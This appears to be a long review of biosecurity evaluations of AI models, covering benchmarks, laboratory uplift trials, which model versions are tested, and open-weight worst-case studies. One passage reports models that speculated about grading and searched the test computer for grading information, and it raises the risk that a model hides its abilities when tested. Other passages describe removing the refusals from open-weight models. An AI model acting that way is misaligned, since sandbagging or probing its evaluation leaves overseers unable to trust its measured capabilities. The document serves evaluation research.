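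SecureBio also tested whether success at the robot task carried over to a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a robot while a person loaded the scripts and passed back any error messages. The robot assembled the intended DNA in all three experiments, a higher success rate than in the computer simulation, where the model often failed to check its own work. An automated score can therefore understate what a model achieves with a little human help.

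In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) examined a different skill, the use of specialised biological software. They wanted to know whether agents could help someone with a life-sciences background but no experience of such software. They gave seven models 61 questions about which program suited a task, each in a multiple-choice version with 53 options and an open-ended version. Thirty-two questions described a function in the abstract, and 29 described a particular project with some potential for harm.

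On the abstract questions, six of the seven models scored above 80% in the multiple-choice version. On the project questions, many scores were between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain some of the commercial models' lower scores, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse on the project questions. Lee and colleagues point out that the project questions were not the abstract ones with details added, so they may have been harder.

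The researchers then had the agents operate two programs, one that makes predictions about viral proteins and one that designs proteins. Each agent made ten attempts under each set of instructions. Many models that agreed to do the work had high success rates, but few succeeded every time, and the results varied with the protein. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused so many of the tasks involving viruses that the study provides little evidence of their ability at them.

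Most failures came from small mistakes, such as following a sensible procedure but overlooking one detail in the data. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the protein-design task because the computer had no graphics processors, although it had been told that it could manage without them. Lee and colleagues think a person who asked follow-up questions could have prevented many such failures. If so, the success rates are a better guide to what an agent does alone than to what an inexperienced person could do with it.

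Supplying more biological information did not reliably help the agents, and on one task they did worse with more. A user's expertise may therefore add less than expected when the obstacle is the software. Earlier models had much less success with this kind of work. Lee and colleagues note that in OpenAI's report on o1, the success rate on a task using AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, was 10% for a specially trained GPT-4o and 0% for o1 itself. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't an exact measure of how fast agents have improved. RAND did not test whether the proteins its agents designed would work, and it warns against reading the results as evidence that they would.

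### Saturation

In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice biology tests. By June 2025, they had clearly passed the experts and were approaching perfect scores on most of those tests, with VCT an exception. Cai describes many biological benchmarks as "pretty much saturated".

The expert average on VCT is no longer a useful dividing line. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison also exceeded the expert reference on HPCT. A developer would learn nothing more about the risk from finding that its next model had beaten the experts too. VCT itself is not strictly saturated, since the best score in that comparison was 56.4% and the models' scores varied widely.

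Designers respond by writing harder tests, such as World-Class Biology and the agent tasks. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that a benchmark typically lasts a few generations of models, and that testers can keep a continuous record if each new test overlaps with the old one. This works for measuring progress if someone runs both tests on the same models. But each new test starts with no past results, and testers have less time to learn what its scores mean before it saturates too.

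### Why a low score is better evidence than a high one

To guide someone through difficult laboratory work, a model needs the relevant knowledge and the ability to explain it clearly, identify what the person has misunderstood and give advice they can act on. A model that fails a good test of the knowledge probably can't provide this guidance, but one that passes may still lack one of the other abilities.

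A calculation with invented figures shows how uneven the two results are. Before the test, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could give dangerous help. A model that could do so would pass the test 95% of the time. A model that could not would still pass 60% of the time, because much of the knowledge is ordinary biology. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is dangerous after each result:

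- After a low score: (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 3%.
- After a high score: (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 28%.

The low score removes most of the concern, while the high score raises it by eight percentage points. This is why Epoch AI regards a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk and a high score as "highly ambiguous".

But a low score is reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's full ability. Suppose a dangerous model would fail the same test 30% of the time because the testers gave it poor instructions or no tools. The chance that a model with a low score is dangerous is then (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 16%, hardly lower than the original 20%. A model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Reflection found that several models, including Beam, speculated about how it would grade their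 work, and that some searched the test computer for information about the grading. They found nothing useful, but their behaviour shows that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

This asymmetry becomes more of a problem as benchmarks saturate. Low scores could support a claim that a model lacked a dangerous ability, but most leading models now score well, and high scores are ambiguous. Developers therefore need harder tests before they can rule out such an ability.

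### Benchmarks in a hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio's answer to critics of benchmarks is that they compare them with the wrong alternative. It ranks the evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to strongest:

1. Theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from past attacks about what an AI model would make easier.
2. Tests of the model on a computer, which include benchmarks, agent tasks and questioning by experts.
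3. Trials that measure how much a model helps people in a real laboratory.
4. Actual attacks or near-misses in which AI played a part.

Theoretical arguments persuaded many people to take the risk seriously, but they won't convince a sceptic. Nobody wants the fourth kind of evidence, an actual attack, and even that might not show whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI. The practical choice is between the second and third kinds, benchmarks and laboratory trials. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again, while a large enough laboratory trial costs millions. Researchers might repeat such a trial once a year, but not for every model. SecureBio compares benchmarks to the laboratory experiments that drug developers run before testing a drug on patients.

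The main objection to benchmarks is that they miss the obstacles that would stop an attacker. Epoch AI discusses two of these. One is physical skill, which a written question can't test. The other is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain without attracting attention. It grants that existing tests hardly cover either, but doubts that this makes the objection decisive. Virologists do not seem to consider physical skill much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

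SecureBio accepts much of the criticism. It says that the link between test scores and potential harm is "poorly understood", and that developers could have an incentive to lower a model's score without making the model less dangerous. It also has a stake in the debate, since it develops benchmarks that AI companies use. Its argument about cost is still sound. A developer with a new model every few months needs a way to decide which models to study more closely, and it can use a benchmark for that even if the benchmark doesn't predict an attack.

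The objection has more force when someone uses a high score as evidence of uplift. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, although o3 had by then scored twice the expert average on VCT. In Reflection's planning trial, 20 people without a scientific education used either Beam or Kimi K3, which both scored well above the expert references on all four of Reflection's question sets. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero for their plans. That trial was small and the marking was demanding, but the participants did not acquire the knowledge that the models had shown in the benchmarks. Novices do seem to gain more when the task is itself a set of benchmark questions, as Zhang and colleagues found.

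SecureBio proposes to connect the two kinds of evidence by looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory. The term comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses to estimate protection against disease. If a model in a trial failed to warn participants about a common mistake, designers could write a benchmark task to test whether later models catch it. A few large trials could then help researchers interpret many cheap tests, but SecureBio says researchers still have to find these correlations.

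## Trials of practical laboratory and computational work

Plans and question sets measure what people or models can write down. Many specialists in biological weapons think attackers fail mainly because they lack tacit knowledge, and some also cite a lack of equipment. If they are right, a model could write excellent answers and still give an attacker little help. Researchers therefore began running trials in which people do the laboratory or computational work.

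### Tacit knowledge as a barrier

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, sets out the sceptics' case in detail. Much of her evidence comes from past weapons programmes. Soviet production plants received samples and extensive written procedures for two weapons, but could not make either until the designers came to help. One plant took five years, and its staff also had to adapt the procedure to their own site because equipment, materials and even water differ between laboratories.

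In her account, tacit knowledge exists at several levels. Individuals build up skill through years of practice and may not know exactly which of their actions make an experiment work. A team has knowledge that no single member has, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. A chatbot's instructions supply neither kind of knowledge, and a beginner cannot tell which of the instructions are wrong. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* stresses physical skill, such as the muscle memory needed for delicate procedures.

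The sceptics differ about equipment. Imperiale lists it among the things an attacker would still need. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in an interview (Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*) that the technology is commercially available because it has ordinary uses, and that people wrongly conclude from this that the weapons are easy to make.

The usual reply is that much tacit knowledge is not manual. Working out why an experiment failed, or judging from a photograph whether cells are healthy, takes experience rather than dexterity, and experienced people can often explain how they do it. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. The later RAND paper on models from 2024 makes a similar argument about language models. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that colleagues who work side by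 side can put one form of tacit knowledge into words, but argues that the other forms remain tacit.

The essay *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) separates two questions that the dispute combines, whether tacit knowledge is what limits attackers and whether AI lowers that barrier. A laboratory trial can help show whether AI lowers the barrier for the techniques tested, but it can't settle whether tacit knowledge is what limits attackers, because no trial covers a whole weapons programme, and the Soviet failures came in production, long after the design stage.

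### Early laboratory studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran one of the first practical trials, which Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. The trial tested o1, which OpenAI made available to the researchers. Ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience spent three days on a routine exercise with bacteria, some using the model and the internet and the others only the internet. Even with five people in each group, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss a useful amount of help.

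In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write procedures for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. This weakens the claim that models can produce only vague or unusable instructions, but it concerns the quality of the procedures, which someone would still have to carry out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports a much larger trial, describes hands-on laboratory studies as rare, small or short, and cites the institute's report, the Los Alamos study and work by Anthropic as examples.

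### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that larger trial for eight weeks from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half came from biological fields, so a "novice" here lacks laboratory practice but may know a fair amount of biology.

Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Before the assignment, all participants had four hours of training in how to use language models. Everyone then had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. The group with models could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and received new ones as the companies released them. These models ran without safety classifiers, the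 filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

The five tasks together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials and had no biological connection to one another:

- measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture)
- joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning)
- producing a harmless virus
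- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

The main outcome, which Active Site registered in advance, was success at all three of the middle tasks. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no procedure. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

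The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
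| Cell culture, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the main outcome, or in any single task when they counted all participants. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The significant result in the last row of the table deserves some caution, because the analysis excluded people who dropped out or missed sessions, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

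Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be harder than it was, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, skills people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded without anyone to teach them, which is evidence against a strong version of the sceptics' claim, at least for this technique.

Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day. But both they and the participants without models named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

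### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the comparison between the groups is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more completions in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's 6.6%.

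Five people succeeded with the internet alone, so 13 of the 77 with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. Active Site had assumed much higher success rates when it chose the sample size. If 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models had completed the core tasks, the trial would have had 90% power. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

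A 95% interval for the success rate of novices with models runs from about 2% to 13%, so it is safe to conclude that few people like these could complete all three tasks in eight weeks, even with the best models of mid-2025. The trial is less informative about how much the models helped, and it doesn't establish that they made no difference.

Hong and colleagues looked for smaller effects by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate for every step except the final step of molecular cloning. These results are not independent, because someone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones. But the researchers also analyzed how far people got in each task, and estimated an 81% to 96% probability that the models helped, depending on the task.

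They also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. From this they estimated that access to language models would multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value lies in this range with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

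This is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They also assumed that results from one task are informative about the others. The estimate is for a single task. Multiplying the effect across three independent tasks would give an uplift of almost 2.9, but their direct estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

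The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project, and the molecular cloning was simpler than usual. Completing the core tasks would therefore not have shown that someone could make a dangerous virus alone.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Some people thought the result confirmed that tacit knowledge is the barrier, and others thought the models were not good enough yet. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues looked for evidence in the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the group that had used models, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The analysis was a joint project of SecureBio and RAND.

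The examination began with an early stage of the molecular cloning task that requires no manual skill. Before starting bench work, participants had to study DNA sequences on a computer, choose the pieces that would fit together and decide how to join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to produce the right result, so the main difficulty seemed to be the bench work.

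But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, of which only some were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked which ones people used in their last attempt:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Assigned to use models | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded in the laboratory. In the new count, the rate could be as high as 12 of 29 (41%). The models often gave wrong advice, and many participants evidently did not notice. If all 60 participants had chosen correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task.

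That calculation is probably optimistic, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed for another reason. Their count alone also does not explain why the two groups did about equally well. Hong and colleagues had found that both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, which suggests the models gave no advantage at this step, but that finding relies on the less strict count.

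Even so, the transcripts weaken the argument that the trial confirmed manual skill is a barrier. Models seem to have helped most with cell culture, a hands-on task, while many of the failures in molecular cloning began with a problem on a computer. But the errors support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that a beginner cannot judge whether a model's advice is correct. A better model would make fewer errors, but the beginner would be no better at spotting the rest.

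### Large uplift on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues studied novices whose work was entirely on a computer. They used eight sets of tasks, including VCT and *ABC-Bench*, and recruited two groups of participants:

- Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each alternated between using models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare the same person under both conditions.
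- Forty-seven people with a background in science or engineering and experience of programming in Python did longer tasks that involved coding. Most did one task, either with models or without them.

Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The paper describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so accuracies of 5% and 17% correspond to odds of about 0.05 and 0.20. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large uplift.

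| Task set | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| HPCT (laboratory work with human pathogens) | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| DNA fragment design in *ABC-Bench* | 0.778 | 0.167 |
| Long-form virology (a design task) | 0.534 | 0.582 |

Novices with models also scored higher than the experts' averages on VCT (22.2%) and HPCT (31.0%), although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The novices scored lower than the experts on MBCT, the molecular biology test.

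The task in the last row is the only one where the models added nothing. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given all participants in that task the main scientific paper they needed. If so, much of the uplift in the other tasks came from the models supplying knowledge that people could not find for themselves. But this comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the task, and some models refused to help.

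Participants were overconfident with or without language models. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without were right about 35% of the time. In a real laboratory, acting on a confident but wrong answer can waste days of work.

The large effect also comes from a small and unusual group. Ten participants answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, and some participants in the study had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. The design makes the comparison within this group fairly reliable, but a wider range of novices might gain less.

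### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials took place around the middle of 2025, and researchers published both in February 2026.

| | Active Site | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with little laboratory experience | 10 people from non-scientific fields and 47 with technical backgrounds |
| Task | Laboratory work | Written questions and coding |
| Main measure | Success at all three core tasks | Accuracy of answers |
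| Models | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 |
| Training | Four hours for everyone | Some had earlier experience with models |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |

The two trials used largely the same models, so the models probably explain little of the difference. Safeguards are also an unlikely cause, because Active Site's participants used models without classifiers, and 89.6% of participants with model access in the other trial gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards.

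The way each trial measured success matters more. Laboratory participants counted as successful only if they completed three difficult tasks, whereas each correct answer on a question set added to the score. The baselines also limited the possible uplift. Because 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, even a perfect model could have raised the success rate only about 1.8-fold, so a fourfold improvement was impossible. On question sets where people scored 5% without a model, a twentyfold improvement was possible. Odds ratios widen the apparent gap further. The cell culture result is a ratio of 1.25 in success rates but about 1.8 in odds.

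A person answering a set of questions can submit a model's correct answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, they also have to turn the answer into a series of actions, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice.

But the difference between computational and laboratory work can't be the whole explanation, because models also failed at the computer-based part of Active Site's molecular cloning task. In the other trial, people with models did well at a related task, designing DNA fragments. Those participants could program, which may have helped them give the models the right data or check the results.

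The eight-week laboratory trial may have favoured the internet group by giving them time to watch videos, make mistakes and try again, and so learn some of what a model would have told them earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that scores without models stayed largely flat over a session, while scores with models improved on most tasks. Neither trial varied training, time or task separately, so nobody can calculate how much each contributed.

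### Trials with newer models

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025 and handle poorly written prompts better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the advice that models give, not on measurements of what novices do with that advice.

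OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI wanted to include the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday work. The tasks come closer than a quiz to testing non-manual tacit knowledge, but they don't involve a novice working at the bench.

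New trials are slow to organise. In its lessons from the Active Site trial, METR (2026) reports that a team of four worked on it for more than a year. It says the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, rather than cost. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab may help with both staffing and funding. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, though it will also research medicines and vaccines.

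A larger uplift in a future trial would not necessarily mean an equally large increase in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial, in which models made novices five times as successful, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement about a rare event, and forecasters in the same survey had overestimated how well novices would do in the original trial.

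## Which version of the model is tested, and against what alternative

Every test's result depends on which version of the model is tested and what it is compared with, and changing either can reverse the finding. The Active Site trial, for example, used models without safety classifiers and compared them with the internet alone. The same participants might have produced a different result if the classifiers had been on, or if the comparison group had used an older chatbot.

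### What each version can show

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tested several versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. A version modified to stop refusing and given extra training in biology scored above the expert reference of about 20%.

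Testers can choose among four kinds of version:

- The product with its safeguards shows what users can do with the model today.
- A helpful-only model shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed.
- An early checkpoint, which is a copy saved before training ends, gives the developer a warning before release. The finished model may score differently.
- A modified open-weight model shows what a skilled attacker could turn the model into after its release.

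When SecureBio assesses a model before release, it asks the developer for two versions. One is as close as possible to the finished product, including its tools and safeguards. The other has no safety filters or safety training, so SecureBio can measure the model's underlying ability, which matters if someone bypasses the safeguards. SecureBio also reports which versions it had for each test.

A low score is hard to interpret if the study doesn't say which version of the model was tested. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to bring it out, or the safeguards may have blocked it. A developer that publishes only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

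Tests of public versions can also rank models by their willingness to answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, whose behaviour on requests they should decline differed by more than 90 percentage points. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, which judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark. Counting refusals as wrong answers would rank Claude below GLM-5.2, even though SaferAI judged Claude more capable.

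Even a test of the public version can leave out part of the protection. Anthropic runs Claude on systems it oversees, so it can look for misuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic closed accounts after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A test that only scores the model's replies doesn't measure whether the company would have noticed the person asking.

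The table shows which versions some of the main developers' reports used, and what they compared them with.

| Developer and model | Version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | As released; without refusals; without refusals and with extra training in biology | o3 without refusals, other open-weight models, experts |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (planning trial) | Safeguards removed | People with the internet only |
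| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Judged as it would be without safeguards | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Not given in *BioTIER*'s summary | The company's own alert threshold and critical capability level |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Open-weight model with added tools | People with the internet only |
| Meta, Code World Model | Open-weight model | Experts and other open models |

The entries for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Pro come from *BioTIER*, which reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold but stayed below the critical level. That result is evidence that the model lacked the ability if the tested version could not refuse requests. Otherwise, it may only show that the safeguards worked.

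### How elicitation changes a score

Even with its refusals removed, a model may perform below its full ability because it has no web access, too little time, only one attempt or a vague question.

Access to tools can make a large difference to a model's scores. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a web browser because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improves scores on biological tests. They attribute most of the improvement in their modified model to browsing and to the model no longer refusing requests.

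Test results can depend on how much time the model and the testers have. Many current models can be set to work longer on a problem before they answer, and OpenAI used the longest setting throughout its study. Testers also need time to learn what a model responds to. Attackers have no release deadline, but McCaslin and colleagues note that testers often work under intense pressure from commercial release schedules.

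The value of extra attempts depends on whether anyone can recognise a good answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. The chance of at least one correct answer in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, so an expert who can recognise that answer benefits greatly. But if the testers take the most common answer, more attempts make the wrong one more likely to be chosen. Wallace and colleagues tried taking the most common answer on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and found no improvement. That result is weak evidence of what a person able to judge the answers could gain from the same attempts.

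Expert prompting is the hardest element to standardise because it depends on the specialist's own knowledge. Testers who use only standard instructions will underestimate what a specialist could get from the model, though their results may be closer to what a novice would get.

Weak elicitation usually underestimates what a model can do. A model that reaches a dangerous score with poor tools and one attempt has shown the ability, but one that falls short may only have needed more help. For example, suppose a developer sets its danger line at 60% and its model scores 50% with plain instructions. If browsing would add eight points and better prompts another five, the model can actually score 63%, which is above the line. To rule out the ability, the developer has to show that it tried what a capable attacker would try, or leave a margin for what it did not try.

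The margin also has to cover improvements after the test, such as better tools or prompts that people may find months later. The developer of a closed model can respond by changing its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* is the most detailed published attempt to test an open-weight model as an attacker might use it. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become after release, and whether it would add much to what attackers already had. Earlier open-weight releases had often reported only the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests, which is little help in judging what an attacker could do by modifying the model.

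The assumed attacker has expertise in machine learning and can collect specialised data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far better equipped than the novice in OpenAI's High threshold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that preparing some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have, and use the result as an upper bound on what a novice could gain.

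OpenAI compared its modified gpt-oss-120b with a helpful-only version of o3, which represented what an attacker might get from a closed model despite its safeguards. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. The modified gpt-oss-120b scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the other three of OpenAI's own biological tests. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

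Among open-weight models, the modified version was generally the most capable. But on most tests, another open-weight model performed similarly to the released version without browsing. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and this contributed to its decision to publish the model.

Readers can easily confuse the versions when they repeat such results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on the test of tacit knowledge, whereas Wallace and colleagues put their modified version one point above o3. The two figures may refer to different versions. Both gaps are tiny, but whether the open model appears ahead or behind depends on which figure is cited.

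OpenAI modified its own model but not the other open-weight models, so the study probably overstated how far gpt-oss-120b was ahead of them. But it may have underestimated the model's full ability, because the training data were limited and the tools were simple. Some results also have margins of error several points wide. OpenAI was assessing a model it wanted to release, though publishing the comparison lets outsiders see the assumptions behind the decision.

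OpenAI's choice to compare its modified gpt-oss-120b with a helpful-only o3 matters as much as the modifications themselves. If it had used the public version of o3, any refusals by o3 would have made the open model look like a much larger advance. The public version would have been the right comparison if its safeguards could not be bypassed, but OpenAI's comparison assumes that a determined attacker can bypass them.

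### RAND's study of open-weight models

RAND's 2026 study examined how capable several open-weight models were and how hard it was to remove their safeguards. Steph Guerra, who led the work, said in an interview with RAND that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of the leading closed models and that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She concluded that many capable actors could obtain such a model and stop it from refusing requests.

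Guerra's account suggests that attackers without the large budget assumed in OpenAI's study could also pose a problem. Extra training in biology may be expensive, but removing refusals is not, and most open-weight models already have much of the relevant knowledge. How often an open-weight model refuses is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user could do with it.

Guerra says nobody has a good way to test the risk from beginning to end, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of particular steps. She does not claim these models are enough for an attack.

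*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that a worst-case assessment has to cover what an open-weight model could do after malicious modification. Few developers seem to work to that standard. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four practices for testing open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

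### The choice of baseline

Comparing people who use a model with people who have no help measures everything the model contributes, including facts anyone could find in a library. This tends to exaggerate the danger, because real attackers have other sources. Giving the comparison group a textbook or a scientific paper shows whether the model adds anything to a fixed body of information. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the only task where models brought no benefit was the one where everyone received the main paper.

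Web search is a more realistic alternative, and most of the planning exercises and laboratory trials used it. Comparing a new model with an older one shows only what the new release adds. Comparing a model with an expert measures the model's skill but not uplift, because an attacker who lacks expertise usually can't get an expert's help instead.

Expert baselines can also be calculated in different ways. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, the baseline for finding errors in procedures was 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For questions on tacit knowledge it was 80%, the score that the experts' most common answers would have received. An average expert would probably score lower than either baseline, so a model could beat the average expert and still fall short of OpenAI's baseline.

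### The marginal-risk argument

The case for measuring marginal risk is that restricting a model prevents harm only if the model gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. If they could find the same help with a short search, a restriction burdens students and researchers without stopping attackers. Peppin and colleagues therefore make the comparison with the internet central to their review. They cite the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase biological risk because they gave no information that was not already online.

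The argument is sound as long as the alternative stays the same, but web search has changed. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, and anyone can use a capable chatbot for free. An "internet only" group therefore now has access to AI unless the testers block it.

Suppose a model raises a group's success rate by 20 points compared with people who use no AI. If 30% of the comparison group use a free chatbot that helps them just as much, the measured uplift falls to 20 × (1 − 0.3), or 14 points. The trial would also need about twice as many people to detect the effect, because the required number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.3)². If everyone in the comparison group used the free chatbot, the measured uplift would be zero, even though the model would still add 20 points compared with no AI.

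Testers can block AI tools for the comparison group, but then they compare the model with an internet that most people no longer use. If they allow the tools, they measure only how much better the new model is than the free ones. Both comparisons are legitimate, but testers who report "uplift over the internet" should explain which one they made.

Successive releases create a related problem. The scores in the table are invented. Each is the percentage of people who pass the same harmless test. The developer will add safeguards if a model raises the pass rate by 10 points or more. Of people using web search without any AI, 20% pass. The "search of the day" includes whatever AI is free to use at the time.

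| Invented model | Pass rate with the model | Search of the day | Gain over search of the day | Gain over the previous model | Gain over search without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
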